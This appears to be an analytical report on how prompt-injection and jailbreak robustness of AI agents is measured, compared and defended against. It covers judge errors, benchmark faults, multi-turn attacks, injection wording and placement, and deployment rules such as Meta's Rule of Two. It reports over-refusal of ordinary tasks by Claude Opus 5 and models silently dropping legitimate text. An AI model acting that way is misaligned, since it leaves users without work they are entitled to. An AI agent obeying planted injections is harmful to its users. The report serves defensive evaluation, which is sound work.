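Strong safeguards can hide large differences between models. Without them, attackers broke 81 of the browser scenarios with Opus 4.8, 71 with Mythos 5 and 9 with Sonnet 5. With auto mode on, they broke one with Opus 4.8 and none with the other two. The differences would still affect a company that ran one of these models in its own harness without auto mode.

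Neither published figure applies to customers who use Claude Cowork, one of Anthropic's agent products, with auto mode off. Anthropic ran the browser test in Cowork, which always uses the probes for customers. The 3.7% was measured without them, so it applies to no Cowork customer, and the zero applies only to those who turn on auto mode. Anthropic gives no browser result for the probes alone, and its other tests don't provide a reliable estimate. The probes cut the number of broken coding scenarios from 13 to 4 for Opus 5 but made little difference to Opus 4.8 in computer use, where the number rose from 7 to 8.

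A report also needs to specify which safeguards were on, since some may not affect injections. The safeguards that distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5, for example, don't seem to protect against them. According to The Decoder, attackers on the IPI benchmark had a 2.8% chance of success within 15 attempts against Fable 5, compared with 2.6% against Mythos 5.

### Where the attacks came from

Differences in safeguards could bias Anthropic's comparison of Claude with other companies' models on the IPI benchmark. The rivals' public services may have included safeguards, while Claude had no additional ones. Any such safeguards would make the rival models look more robust than they are on their own, so Claude's lead over the models themselves could be larger than measured.

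The other condition probably made Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate higher than it would have been with attacks developed on other models. Gemini was one of the targets when people wrote the attacks, so some of them exploited its particular weaknesses. A model that wasn't a target faced only attacks that happened to carry over from other models. Anthropic gives no estimate of either bias.

Reusing old attacks can likewise make a new model look more robust than it is. In the coding test, the attacking program was trained against earlier models, so some of the drop from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5 may be due only to outdated attacks. But the drop was just as large in computer use, from 7.14% to 0.54%, where Anthropic optimised the attacker directly on the test cases. Outdated attacks are therefore unlikely to be the main explanation.

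The wording and position of an injection also affect how often models obey it, even when its goal stays the same. Hermon and colleagues tested 48 configurations of model, defence and reasoning level. On average, models obeyed a plainly worded injection 12.0% of the time, and 37.0% of the time when the wording made the user's task look finished. In document editing, moving the injection from the start to the middle cut the rate by 33.2 percentage points, and the rate fell in every configuration. In translation, the rate was 11.5 percentage points higher for an injection at the end than for one at the start.

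A benchmark with one template in one position tests only a small part of what an attacker might do. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies existing benchmarks by the user's task, the injected instruction and how that instruction arrives, and concludes that a good result on one benchmark doesn't establish protection against other kinds of attack. One of them, LLMail-Inject, contains 208,095 different attacks, but all of them target an email assistant. Another, StepJack, splits an attack across several pieces of content that work only when the agent reads them together. A defence tested only on single injections might miss these split attacks.

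### Length of the conversation

Conley and Chang studied what happens when an attacker can keep talking. They sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models, then made 6,986 attacks in longer conversations, where the attacker could rephrase a refused request, adopt a role or escalate gradually. These are some of the attack success rates:

| Model | Single prompts | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
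| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |

For eight of the 15 models, the attack success rate differed by more than 15 percentage points between single prompts and longer conversations. Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning were almost equally vulnerable to single prompts, but in longer conversations Nova was the least vulnerable of all the models and Grok was the most. GPT-5.4 did far better than Nova on single prompts but far worse in conversation.

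Longer conversations may not account for all of these differences, because the two tests seem to have used different collections of prompts. The two Grok settings are easier to compare because the model and the test were the same. Turning reasoning on cut the success rate in conversations by about half, from 88.3% to 43.5%. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that reasoning is off by default and that the researchers found no public benchmark or model card that mentioned such an effect.

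These figures mostly describe jailbreaks. In Cisco's tests, the attacker was the user and the prompts sought things like hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, so the study doesn't show how often an agent would follow instructions in a stranger's email. Most people who plant an injection can't argue with the agent after it refuses. But someone who exchanges emails with the agent can, and a test with a single planted message wouldn't cover that case.

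### Who decides that an attack worked

Many benchmarks count an attack as successful if a particular word appears in the model's output. Chen and colleagues read 1,024 outputs to check their own stricter rule, and found that word matching had counted 67 failed attacks as successes.

Such errors add up when one success is enough to break a scenario. Suppose a judge wrongly flags only one failed attack in 1,000, and its errors are independent. Over 800 attempts, it would report at least one false success in

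1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

of the scenarios that the attacker never broke. A judge that seems accurate on single outputs can therefore be useless for ASR@800.

The way answers are judged can affect the score more than the choice of attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested eight jailbreak methods on three models. One method translates a harmful request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. When they counted every answer without a typical refusal phrase as a success, this method scored 96.0%, the highest of the eight. When a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing, the method scored 2.7%, the lowest. The researchers read the 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

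A judge that sounds stricter doesn't always give a lower score. A classifier trained on human preferences scored the science-fiction attack at zero, while the language-model judge scored it at 37.3%. The researchers had no human verdicts on the individual answers, so they couldn't tell which judge was more accurate.

Using the same judge for every model doesn't solve the problem, because the judge may understand one model's answers better than another's. Let α be the true success rate. If the judge recognises a share t of real successes and wrongly flags a share f of failures, the expected measured rate is

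tα + f(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. For the first model, the judge marks 76% of successful attacks (t) and 16% of failed ones (f) as successful, so the measured rate is 46%. For the second, t is 90% and f is 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks considerably less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. Earlier researchers had noticed a real case in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's particular way of responding safely for harmful behaviour, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

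A judge's false positives matter especially for the leading models, whose true attack success rates may be very low. If attacks succeed 1% of the time and the judge catches every success but wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes, the measured rate is about 3%, and two thirds of the reported successes are false. Checking what the agent did, such as whether it sent the email, avoids many of these errors. Anthropic's browser test used a program to do this. But the check must also be accurate. In INFUSE, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a much higher measured rate when the runs were searched for concrete evidence than when a language model judged the same runs.

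### Faults in the benchmarks

If a benchmark defines success badly, its scores can be misleading even with a perfect judge. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa et al., 2025) reports faulty measures of success, programming errors and weak attacks in several widely used benchmarks. Agent Security Bench counts an attack as successful whenever the agent uses one of the attacker's tools, although several of these tools are harmless. InjecAgent fixes the tools' results in advance, so it can't measure whether the agent still completes the user's task.

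The researchers showed that the attacks were weak by testing a simple defence, in which a language model reads each tool result before the agent does and removes anything suspicious. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, this reduced the attack success rate from 57.7% to zero, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 83.0% to 74.1%. On Agent Security Bench, attacks still succeeded 16.3% of the time, which the researchers blame on harmless tools being counted as attacks. They have an interest in that explanation because it excuses their own defence. But they also say that perfect scores from such a simple method show that the tests are easy, and they built a tougher attack that adapts to the defence.

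The same fault appears in jailbreak tests. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at a study that reported jailbreak success rates above 80% for requests about political activities, which OpenAI's rules were supposed to forbid. They judged that two of the ten requests were clearly acceptable and that answering only one would clearly break the rules, yet a model that answered all ten would have looked very unsafe.

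Published success rates are hard to reproduce because studies define and measure success differently. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), some count any answer that isn't an explicit refusal, others require a serious attempt to help, and others require an answer that would achieve the harmful purpose. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, tried to reproduce published rates and in some cases couldn't match them. It also points to differences in judges, models and settings.

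### What a good score costs

A model can score as secure by silently dropping suspicious text. To measure how often this happens, Hermon and colleagues designed injections that lead to different answers depending on whether the model obeys them, treats them as part of the document or ignores them. In one example, the user asks for a list of the universities mentioned in a document, and someone has inserted a question about which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the injection answers "California", one that treats it as part of the document adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out.

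Fidelity here is the share of cases in which a model doesn't drop the inserted text. None of the 48 configurations combined high security with high fidelity. Llama-3.3-70B had the highest fidelity, 96.5%, but resisted only 47.8% of the injections. Training with SecAlign raised its resistance to 99.3% and lowered its fidelity to 71.0%.

In 252 tests with agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash resisted every injection. A security benchmark would have given them the same perfect score, but their fidelity was 53.2%, 67.1% and 72.6% respectively. The injections were fixed, so the perfect scores are weak evidence of resistance to adaptive attacks. Security training doesn't fully explain the low fidelity of some agents, since Llama-3.3-70B scored only 44.0% in these tests before SecAlign training and 31.7% after it.

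How much this loss matters depends on the job. Hermon and colleagues consider a system that must either keep or drop a suspicious passage. If the passage has probability p of being dangerous, the system should drop it when

p > C(drop) / (C(drop) + C(hijack)),

where C(drop) is the cost of losing harmless text and C(hijack) is the cost of a successful attack. For a payments agent, a hijack might cost 99 times as much as a lost sentence, so the agent should drop anything with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. For a translator, losing a sentence might cost four times as much as a hijack, which puts the threshold at 80%. The same model with the same scores could suit one job and be a poor choice for the other.

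Further training can reduce the loss of fidelity. *SecFid* trained a SecAlign-trained Llama model to prefer answers that kept the injected text as data, then answers that ignored it, and lastly answers that obeyed it. On editing tasks, which this training hadn't included, fidelity rose from 46.5% to 83.2%, while resistance to injections remained about 99%. *SecFid* tried this on only one small model and did not test adaptive attacks.

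Excessive refusals can also make a model less useful. On AgentDyn, with no attack present, Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of the ordinary tasks, while GPT-5.5 completed 83.3% and even the undefended Qwen3.6-27B completed 71.7%. Chen and colleagues inspected the results and found that excessive refusals were a large part of the reason for Opus 5's lower score. The gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 is only eight of the 60 tasks and could be partly chance. Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rate of the models Anthropic compared on the IPI benchmark, but a buyer who saw only that figure wouldn't know about the refusals.

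### What a report must state

Researchers mostly agree on the remedies. Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to define exactly what they are measuring and to report the judge's accuracy separately for each model. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues recommend giving every attack the same number of responses and reporting how failures accumulate over repeated attempts. Conley and Chang want developers to publish results for each attack strategy, because models with similar averages can differ greatly on a single strategy. Hermon and colleagues recommend reporting fidelity alongside security.

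For prompt injection, two scores are comparable only if both reports state the following, and any differences are small enough not to explain the gap:

- the exact model, its reasoning setting, and any compression of its weights
- the harness, and which safeguards were on, including any that the provider applies by default
- the agent's tasks, and whether it was certain to read the injection
- who or what created the attacks, on which models, and whether the attacker could adapt them to the model under test
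- the number of scenarios and of attempts at each, with the success rate per attempt and per scenario
- whether the attacker could continue the conversation after a refusal
- what counted as a success, who or what judged it, and how often that judge was wrong about each model in a sample checked by people
- how many ordinary tasks the model completed with and without attacks, and how often it refused or dropped legitimate content

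## What to assume about a model that has been little tested

The published tests cover a few dozen well-known models. A company may be considering a different one, such as a model released last week, a small one from an obscure developer, one built for a niche like insurance claims, or a copy its own staff have tuned. Such a model is little tested if nobody has published the results of an adaptive attack on it. Good static scores don't change that, as Meta-SecAlign showed. A well-known model can also become little tested again once someone tunes or compresses it.

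### When nobody has reported a failure

A developer may point out that nobody has reported a successful injection against its model. How reassuring this is depends on how many people have tried. Suppose a buyer starts out 90% sure that a determined attacker could hijack the model, and that any serious attempt on a vulnerable model would succeed and become public. Let q be the chance that someone has made a serious attempt. After hearing of no failures, the buyer's estimate that the model is vulnerable should be

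0.9(1 − q) / (0.9(1 − q) + 0.1).

For an obscure model, q might be 5%, which lowers the estimate only from 90% to 89.5%. If q is 80%, the estimate falls to 64%, and if q is 99%, it falls to 8%. The absence of reported successful attacks is therefore quite informative when thousands of people have attacked a model, but tells us very little about a model that few people use.

A starting estimate of 90% is reasonable for a model with no known training against injections, because adaptive attacks on undefended models succeeded almost every time. Assuming that successful attacks become public tends to overstate the model's robustness, since a criminal with a working attack has good reason to keep it secret.

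### What a clean test shows

A buyer who tests the model and sees every attack fail has learned something, but the true success rate may still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true rate were higher than this bound, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. For large n the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

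| Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 720 | 0.4% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% |

A persistent attacker may still succeed against a model with a low bound per attempt. If the true rate were at the bound for 720 attempts, about 0.4%, another 720 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Anthropic points out that a single injection on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads the page. At the same rate, an injection that reached 100,000 agents would hijack about 400 of them.

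The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are. In a test of Claude Code's auto mode commissioned by Anthropic, all 720 attempts failed. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testers used 72 scenarios they had withheld from Anthropic. If they made ten tries at each, and tries at the same scenario tend to have the same result, the sample size is closer to 72 than to 720. The upper bound is then about 4% of scenarios, counting only those in which an attack would succeed within ten tries. If each try at a scenario had a 5% chance of success, all ten would still fail about 60% of the time.

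An extreme case is Fernando Irarrázaval's public challenge to trick an assistant into leaking a secret by emailing it. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenClaw harness. Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, reports that all 6,000 attempts failed. If the attempts were independent trials, they would give an upper bound of 0.05%. But they all targeted the same assistant, with the same secret and the same instructions, which expressly prohibited revealing credentials or running commands because of an email. The challenge therefore tested only one situation, and for n = 1 the formula gives an upper bound of 95%. In Anthropic's computer-use test, attackers broke the same model in most scenarios.

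Every bound of this sort covers only attacks like the ones in the test. AgentDojo's static attacks never succeeded against the SecPO-trained Qwen in 949 combinations of user task and injected task, which gives an upper bound of 0.3% on their success rate. But Chen and colleagues' adaptive search broke the same model in 7 of 80 scenarios. The bound was calculated correctly, but the static attacks were a poor sample of what a determined attacker would try, and running more of them wouldn't have fixed that.

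### What a model's relatives can show

When a model has no results of its own, a buyer may look at those of a predecessor or a larger version. Related models often share their early training, but much of a model's resistance to injection comes from later training. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports that, on identical prompts, Qwen3-4B obeyed 65% of injections before it was trained to follow instructions and 28% afterwards. In both versions, a simple classifier reading the activity in an early layer could separate injections perfectly from ordinary requests. The early version already represented the difference, and the later training changed how the model acted on it. A related model's score is therefore most useful when both models had the same later training, which outsiders often can't check.

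#### Newer and smaller versions

A new version is often more robust than the last, as Grok 4.7 was, but Kimi K3.1 Pro was less robust than Kimi K3. The measured improvement can also depend on how attacks are scored. In INFUSE, a language-model judge found successful attacks in 26.3% of GPT-5's runs and 12.6% of GPT-5.4's, so the rate seemed to have halved. When Nguyen and colleagues used a program to look for concrete evidence, the rates were 25.8% and 19.6%.

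Smaller versions of a model are no easier to predict. On the IPI benchmark, ASR@15 rose from 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. A buyer who assumed that Luna was as robust as Sol would have underestimated its risk by more than half. But in INFUSE, attacks succeeded against GPT-5-Nano only 8.4% of the time, about a third of the rate for GPT-5. This may be partly because Nano was less able to carry out an attacker's task. Without an attack, it completed 65.0% of users' tasks, compared with 92.5% for GPT-5. If that is the reason, a more capable successor could lose some of this apparent robustness.

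General ability isn't a good substitute for a test either. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025), which reports experiments from 2022, found that the more capable models of the GPT-3 era were easier to inject. Across 16 of the models in INFUSE, those with higher MMLU-Pro scores were slightly harder to inject. The correlation between these scores and attack success rates was −0.28, so the scores account for only about 8% of the variation.

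#### Distilled copies

Developers often make a small model by distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a student can acquire part of a robust teacher's resistance to altered inputs, especially if its training includes attacks. Research on jailbreaks is less encouraging. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) cites several studies in which robustness passed from teacher to student, but also one in which every distillation method tested could make models less safe. Its own attempt to prevent jailbreaks through distillation also made models less safe.

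Neither paper measures prompt injection, but the way distillation works suggests what to look for. A student that sees only the teacher's answers to clean inputs gets no practice at ignoring an injection. *RAISED* (2026) describes a method that supplies this practice. A frozen copy of the model works through tasks with clean tool results, and the trainers record the probabilities it gives to each next token. They then plant injections in some of the tool results and train the student to give the same probabilities anyway. In symbols, the training minimises

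D(q ‖ p(· | h′)),

where q is the frozen model's prediction from the clean text, p is the student's prediction, and h′ is the text with or without an injection. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two predictions match. A buyer of a distilled model should therefore ask whether its training included injected text. The reputation of the teacher says little by itself. Jatmo's single-task models, for example, learned from a teacher that was very easy to inject, yet resisted nearly all of the static attacks in their first test.

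#### Compressed and fine-tuned copies

Many companies run a compressed (quantised) copy of an open model to save money. Gungor and colleagues found that compressing six small models to 4 bits raised the average success rate of their attacks from 52% to 78%. But among models that they had also tuned on cybersecurity questions, attacks succeeded less often on the compressed copies than on the uncompressed ones, at 72% compared with 76% after tuning on one dataset and 65% compared with 84% after tuning on another. Because the attacks were jailbreaks rather than prompt injections, and the set-up may have changed in ways other than compression, the study doesn't show whether compression makes a model more or less resistant to injection.

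The 8-bit copy of the SecPO-trained Qwen still resisted every static attack from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The uncompressed model had also resisted all of these attacks, but the adaptive search then broke it in some scenarios. Chen and colleagues report no adaptive test of the compressed copy.

Fine-tuned copies deserve the most suspicion, because tuning changes the weights that make a model resistant and can remove much of its caution, as it did in the cybersecurity models. A weak result for the original model is a good reason to distrust a copy, unless someone has since trained the copy against injections. There is less reason to trust a copy because the original did well.

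### The case for treating every model as hijackable

The lack of a test matters less to people who think injection can't be prevented, because they wouldn't trust a model with much whatever its score. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix most confused deputies, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and that designers should plan for attacks to succeed.

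Designers should assume that an injection can do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. They should then restrict those tools with ordinary software that doesn't rely on the model's judgement. If the remaining risk is too high, the job may not suit a language model. One simple rule, which David C takes from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An agent that had read a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger was allowed to do. David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries and the early failures may reveal them.

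Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same caution into a checklist. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An email assistant that summarises the inbox and sends replies has all three properties, so a planted email could make it forward private messages to an attacker. Meta suggests several ways to prevent this. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no real data, or send email only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent that needs all three properties to do its job should not work unsupervised.

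Meta's rule builds on what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication. McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, describes the rule as a generalisation, since it covers any change an agent can make, not only messages that leak data.

This approach works for a model that has no test score. It also doesn't depend on recognising attacks, so it can limit the damage from planted data that contains no instruction. But Meta acknowledges that an agent can follow the rule and still give its user false information, as the medical models did when someone planted a misleading note in a patient's record.

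### The case for relying on robustness as one layer

Chen and colleagues think their results weaken the claim that "you cannot rely on a model to be secure". Without a detector, their SecPO-trained model resisted most attacks of kinds absent from its training. They don't consider injection solved, and they recommend combining robust models with detectors and sandboxes, which confine a program to a limited part of a computer. But they point out that sandboxes also fail, citing several cases from 2026, including two escapes from the sandbox of OpenAI's Codex. If every layer can fail, it is useful to have a model that resists most attacks and to measure how many it resists.

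Anthropic has gone further in acting on such measurements. Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode and that it had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Willison (2026) quotes another employee, Boris Cherny, who called Claude Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet". Anthropic also argues that its adaptive tests are harder than real life because its attackers can optimise against the test scenarios and try many times, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target and risks detection with each attempt.

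OpenAI expects training and safeguards to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. It hopes people will eventually trust an agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague". For now, it advises users to keep its browser agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need and to give it specific tasks. A broad request, such as to review emails and "take whatever action is needed", makes it easier for hidden instructions to influence the agent.

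So the two sides agree on more practical advice than their slogans suggest. As Schneier on Security puts it, preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. Meta's rule applies only "until robustness research" lets developers reliably detect and refuse injections, though Meta doesn't say how reliable detection and refusal would have to be.

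### How each side replies

Advocates of relying on robustness have a good objection to one part of the cautious approach, asking a person to approve risky actions. Anthropic reported a study in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one ordinary permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of such commands. Anthropic has an interest in this result, and people may be more careful with their own computers than in a paid study. Still, Willison finds it convincing that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe, and Meta warns that users may approve an action without looking.

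Willison would limit what the agent can reach. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, and he described a case he thought auto mode couldn't handle, in which a project's instructions tell the agent to run a package that turns out to be malicious. After Rehberger attacked auto mode in a related way later that month, Willison concluded that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker. The sandbox escapes that Chen and colleagues cite are a fair objection to that conclusion, but they justify adding other layers rather than removing the sandbox.

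The strongest objection to caution is that it makes agents less useful. The Record notes that the rule of dropping a model's privileges would, according to the rule's own author, "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Meta expects its rule to fit badly with agents that work in the background, where stopping for approval is disruptive or ineffective. Chen and colleagues write that the risk of injection has already held back the use of agents, and cite Apple's delay of a more personalised Siri. Caution inside the model also limits its usefulness, as Claude Opus 5's refusals of ordinary tasks showed.

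Restricting what a model can do reduces its usefulness much more for some tasks than for others. A model that summarises public reports loses almost nothing if it can't send email or open private files. An assistant that manages someone's inbox would lose most of its value under the same limits, so its owner has a much better reason to pay for testing.

The argument for relying on robustness rests on measurements of particular models, such as Opus 5 or the SecPO-trained Qwen, so it hardly applies yet to a little-tested model. Those measurements are good evidence that a model can be robust, but they don't show that an unmeasured one is.

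### A default, and the evidence that would relax it

The sensible default is to assume that a determined attacker can make a little-tested model do anything its tools allow, and to give the model only the access its owner could tolerate an attacker having.

An insurer's own tuned model that reads letters from claimants, looks up customer records and pays claims has all three of Meta's properties. The insurer could let the model recommend a payment, while ordinary software enforces a maximum amount and pays only into the account already on file. It could also show the model only the record of the customer whose letter it is reading. Staff could approve unusual claims, but their approval shouldn't be the main protection, given how often the testers approved a dangerous command.

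Some simple defences are worth trying straight away, though they don't justify a different default assumption. Nguyen and colleagues tested several on five models, using 20 fixed attacks and tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. Adding explicit instructions to ignore injections cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. Labelling each piece of text with its source cut it by 32.5 percentage points. Rewording incoming text helped on average but made attacks more successful against two of the models. The effect on usefulness was even less predictable. With the explicit instructions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's task completion rose by 42.4 points and Gemma 3 12B's fell by 16.9, so the owner of an untested model would have to measure the effect on that model.

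Justifying more access would take an adaptive test of the exact version in use, after any tuning or compression, in the harness and with the kinds of tools it will have. Cost is no longer much of a reason to skip this test, because Chen and colleagues have released software that runs up to 800 attempts on each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios for less than $200. If the model resisted every attack in all 80 scenarios, the upper bound on the share of similar scenarios in which an attack would succeed within 800 attempts of that kind would be 3.7%. Lowering the bound to 1% would require the model to resist every attack in 299 independent scenarios.

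Finding no successful attacks is stronger evidence of robustness if the test gave the attacker advantages that a real one wouldn't have. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) makes this argument for robustness-trained models. Its auditors use versions of the model saved partway through defensive training to help find attacks on the finished model. A model that withstands such an attacker will probably withstand weaker ones of the same kind. The evidence is also stronger if someone other than the developer ran the test and the model still completed its ordinary tasks. A new version, further tuning or a new set of tools is a reason to repeat the test.

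Access can then grow in stages, starting with actions that are easy to undo. The insurer might let the model pay only small claims automatically at first and raise the limit later. Irreversible actions should come last, if at all. After 6,000 emails had failed to extract the secret from Irarrázaval's assistant, Willison still advised against deploying any system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage.
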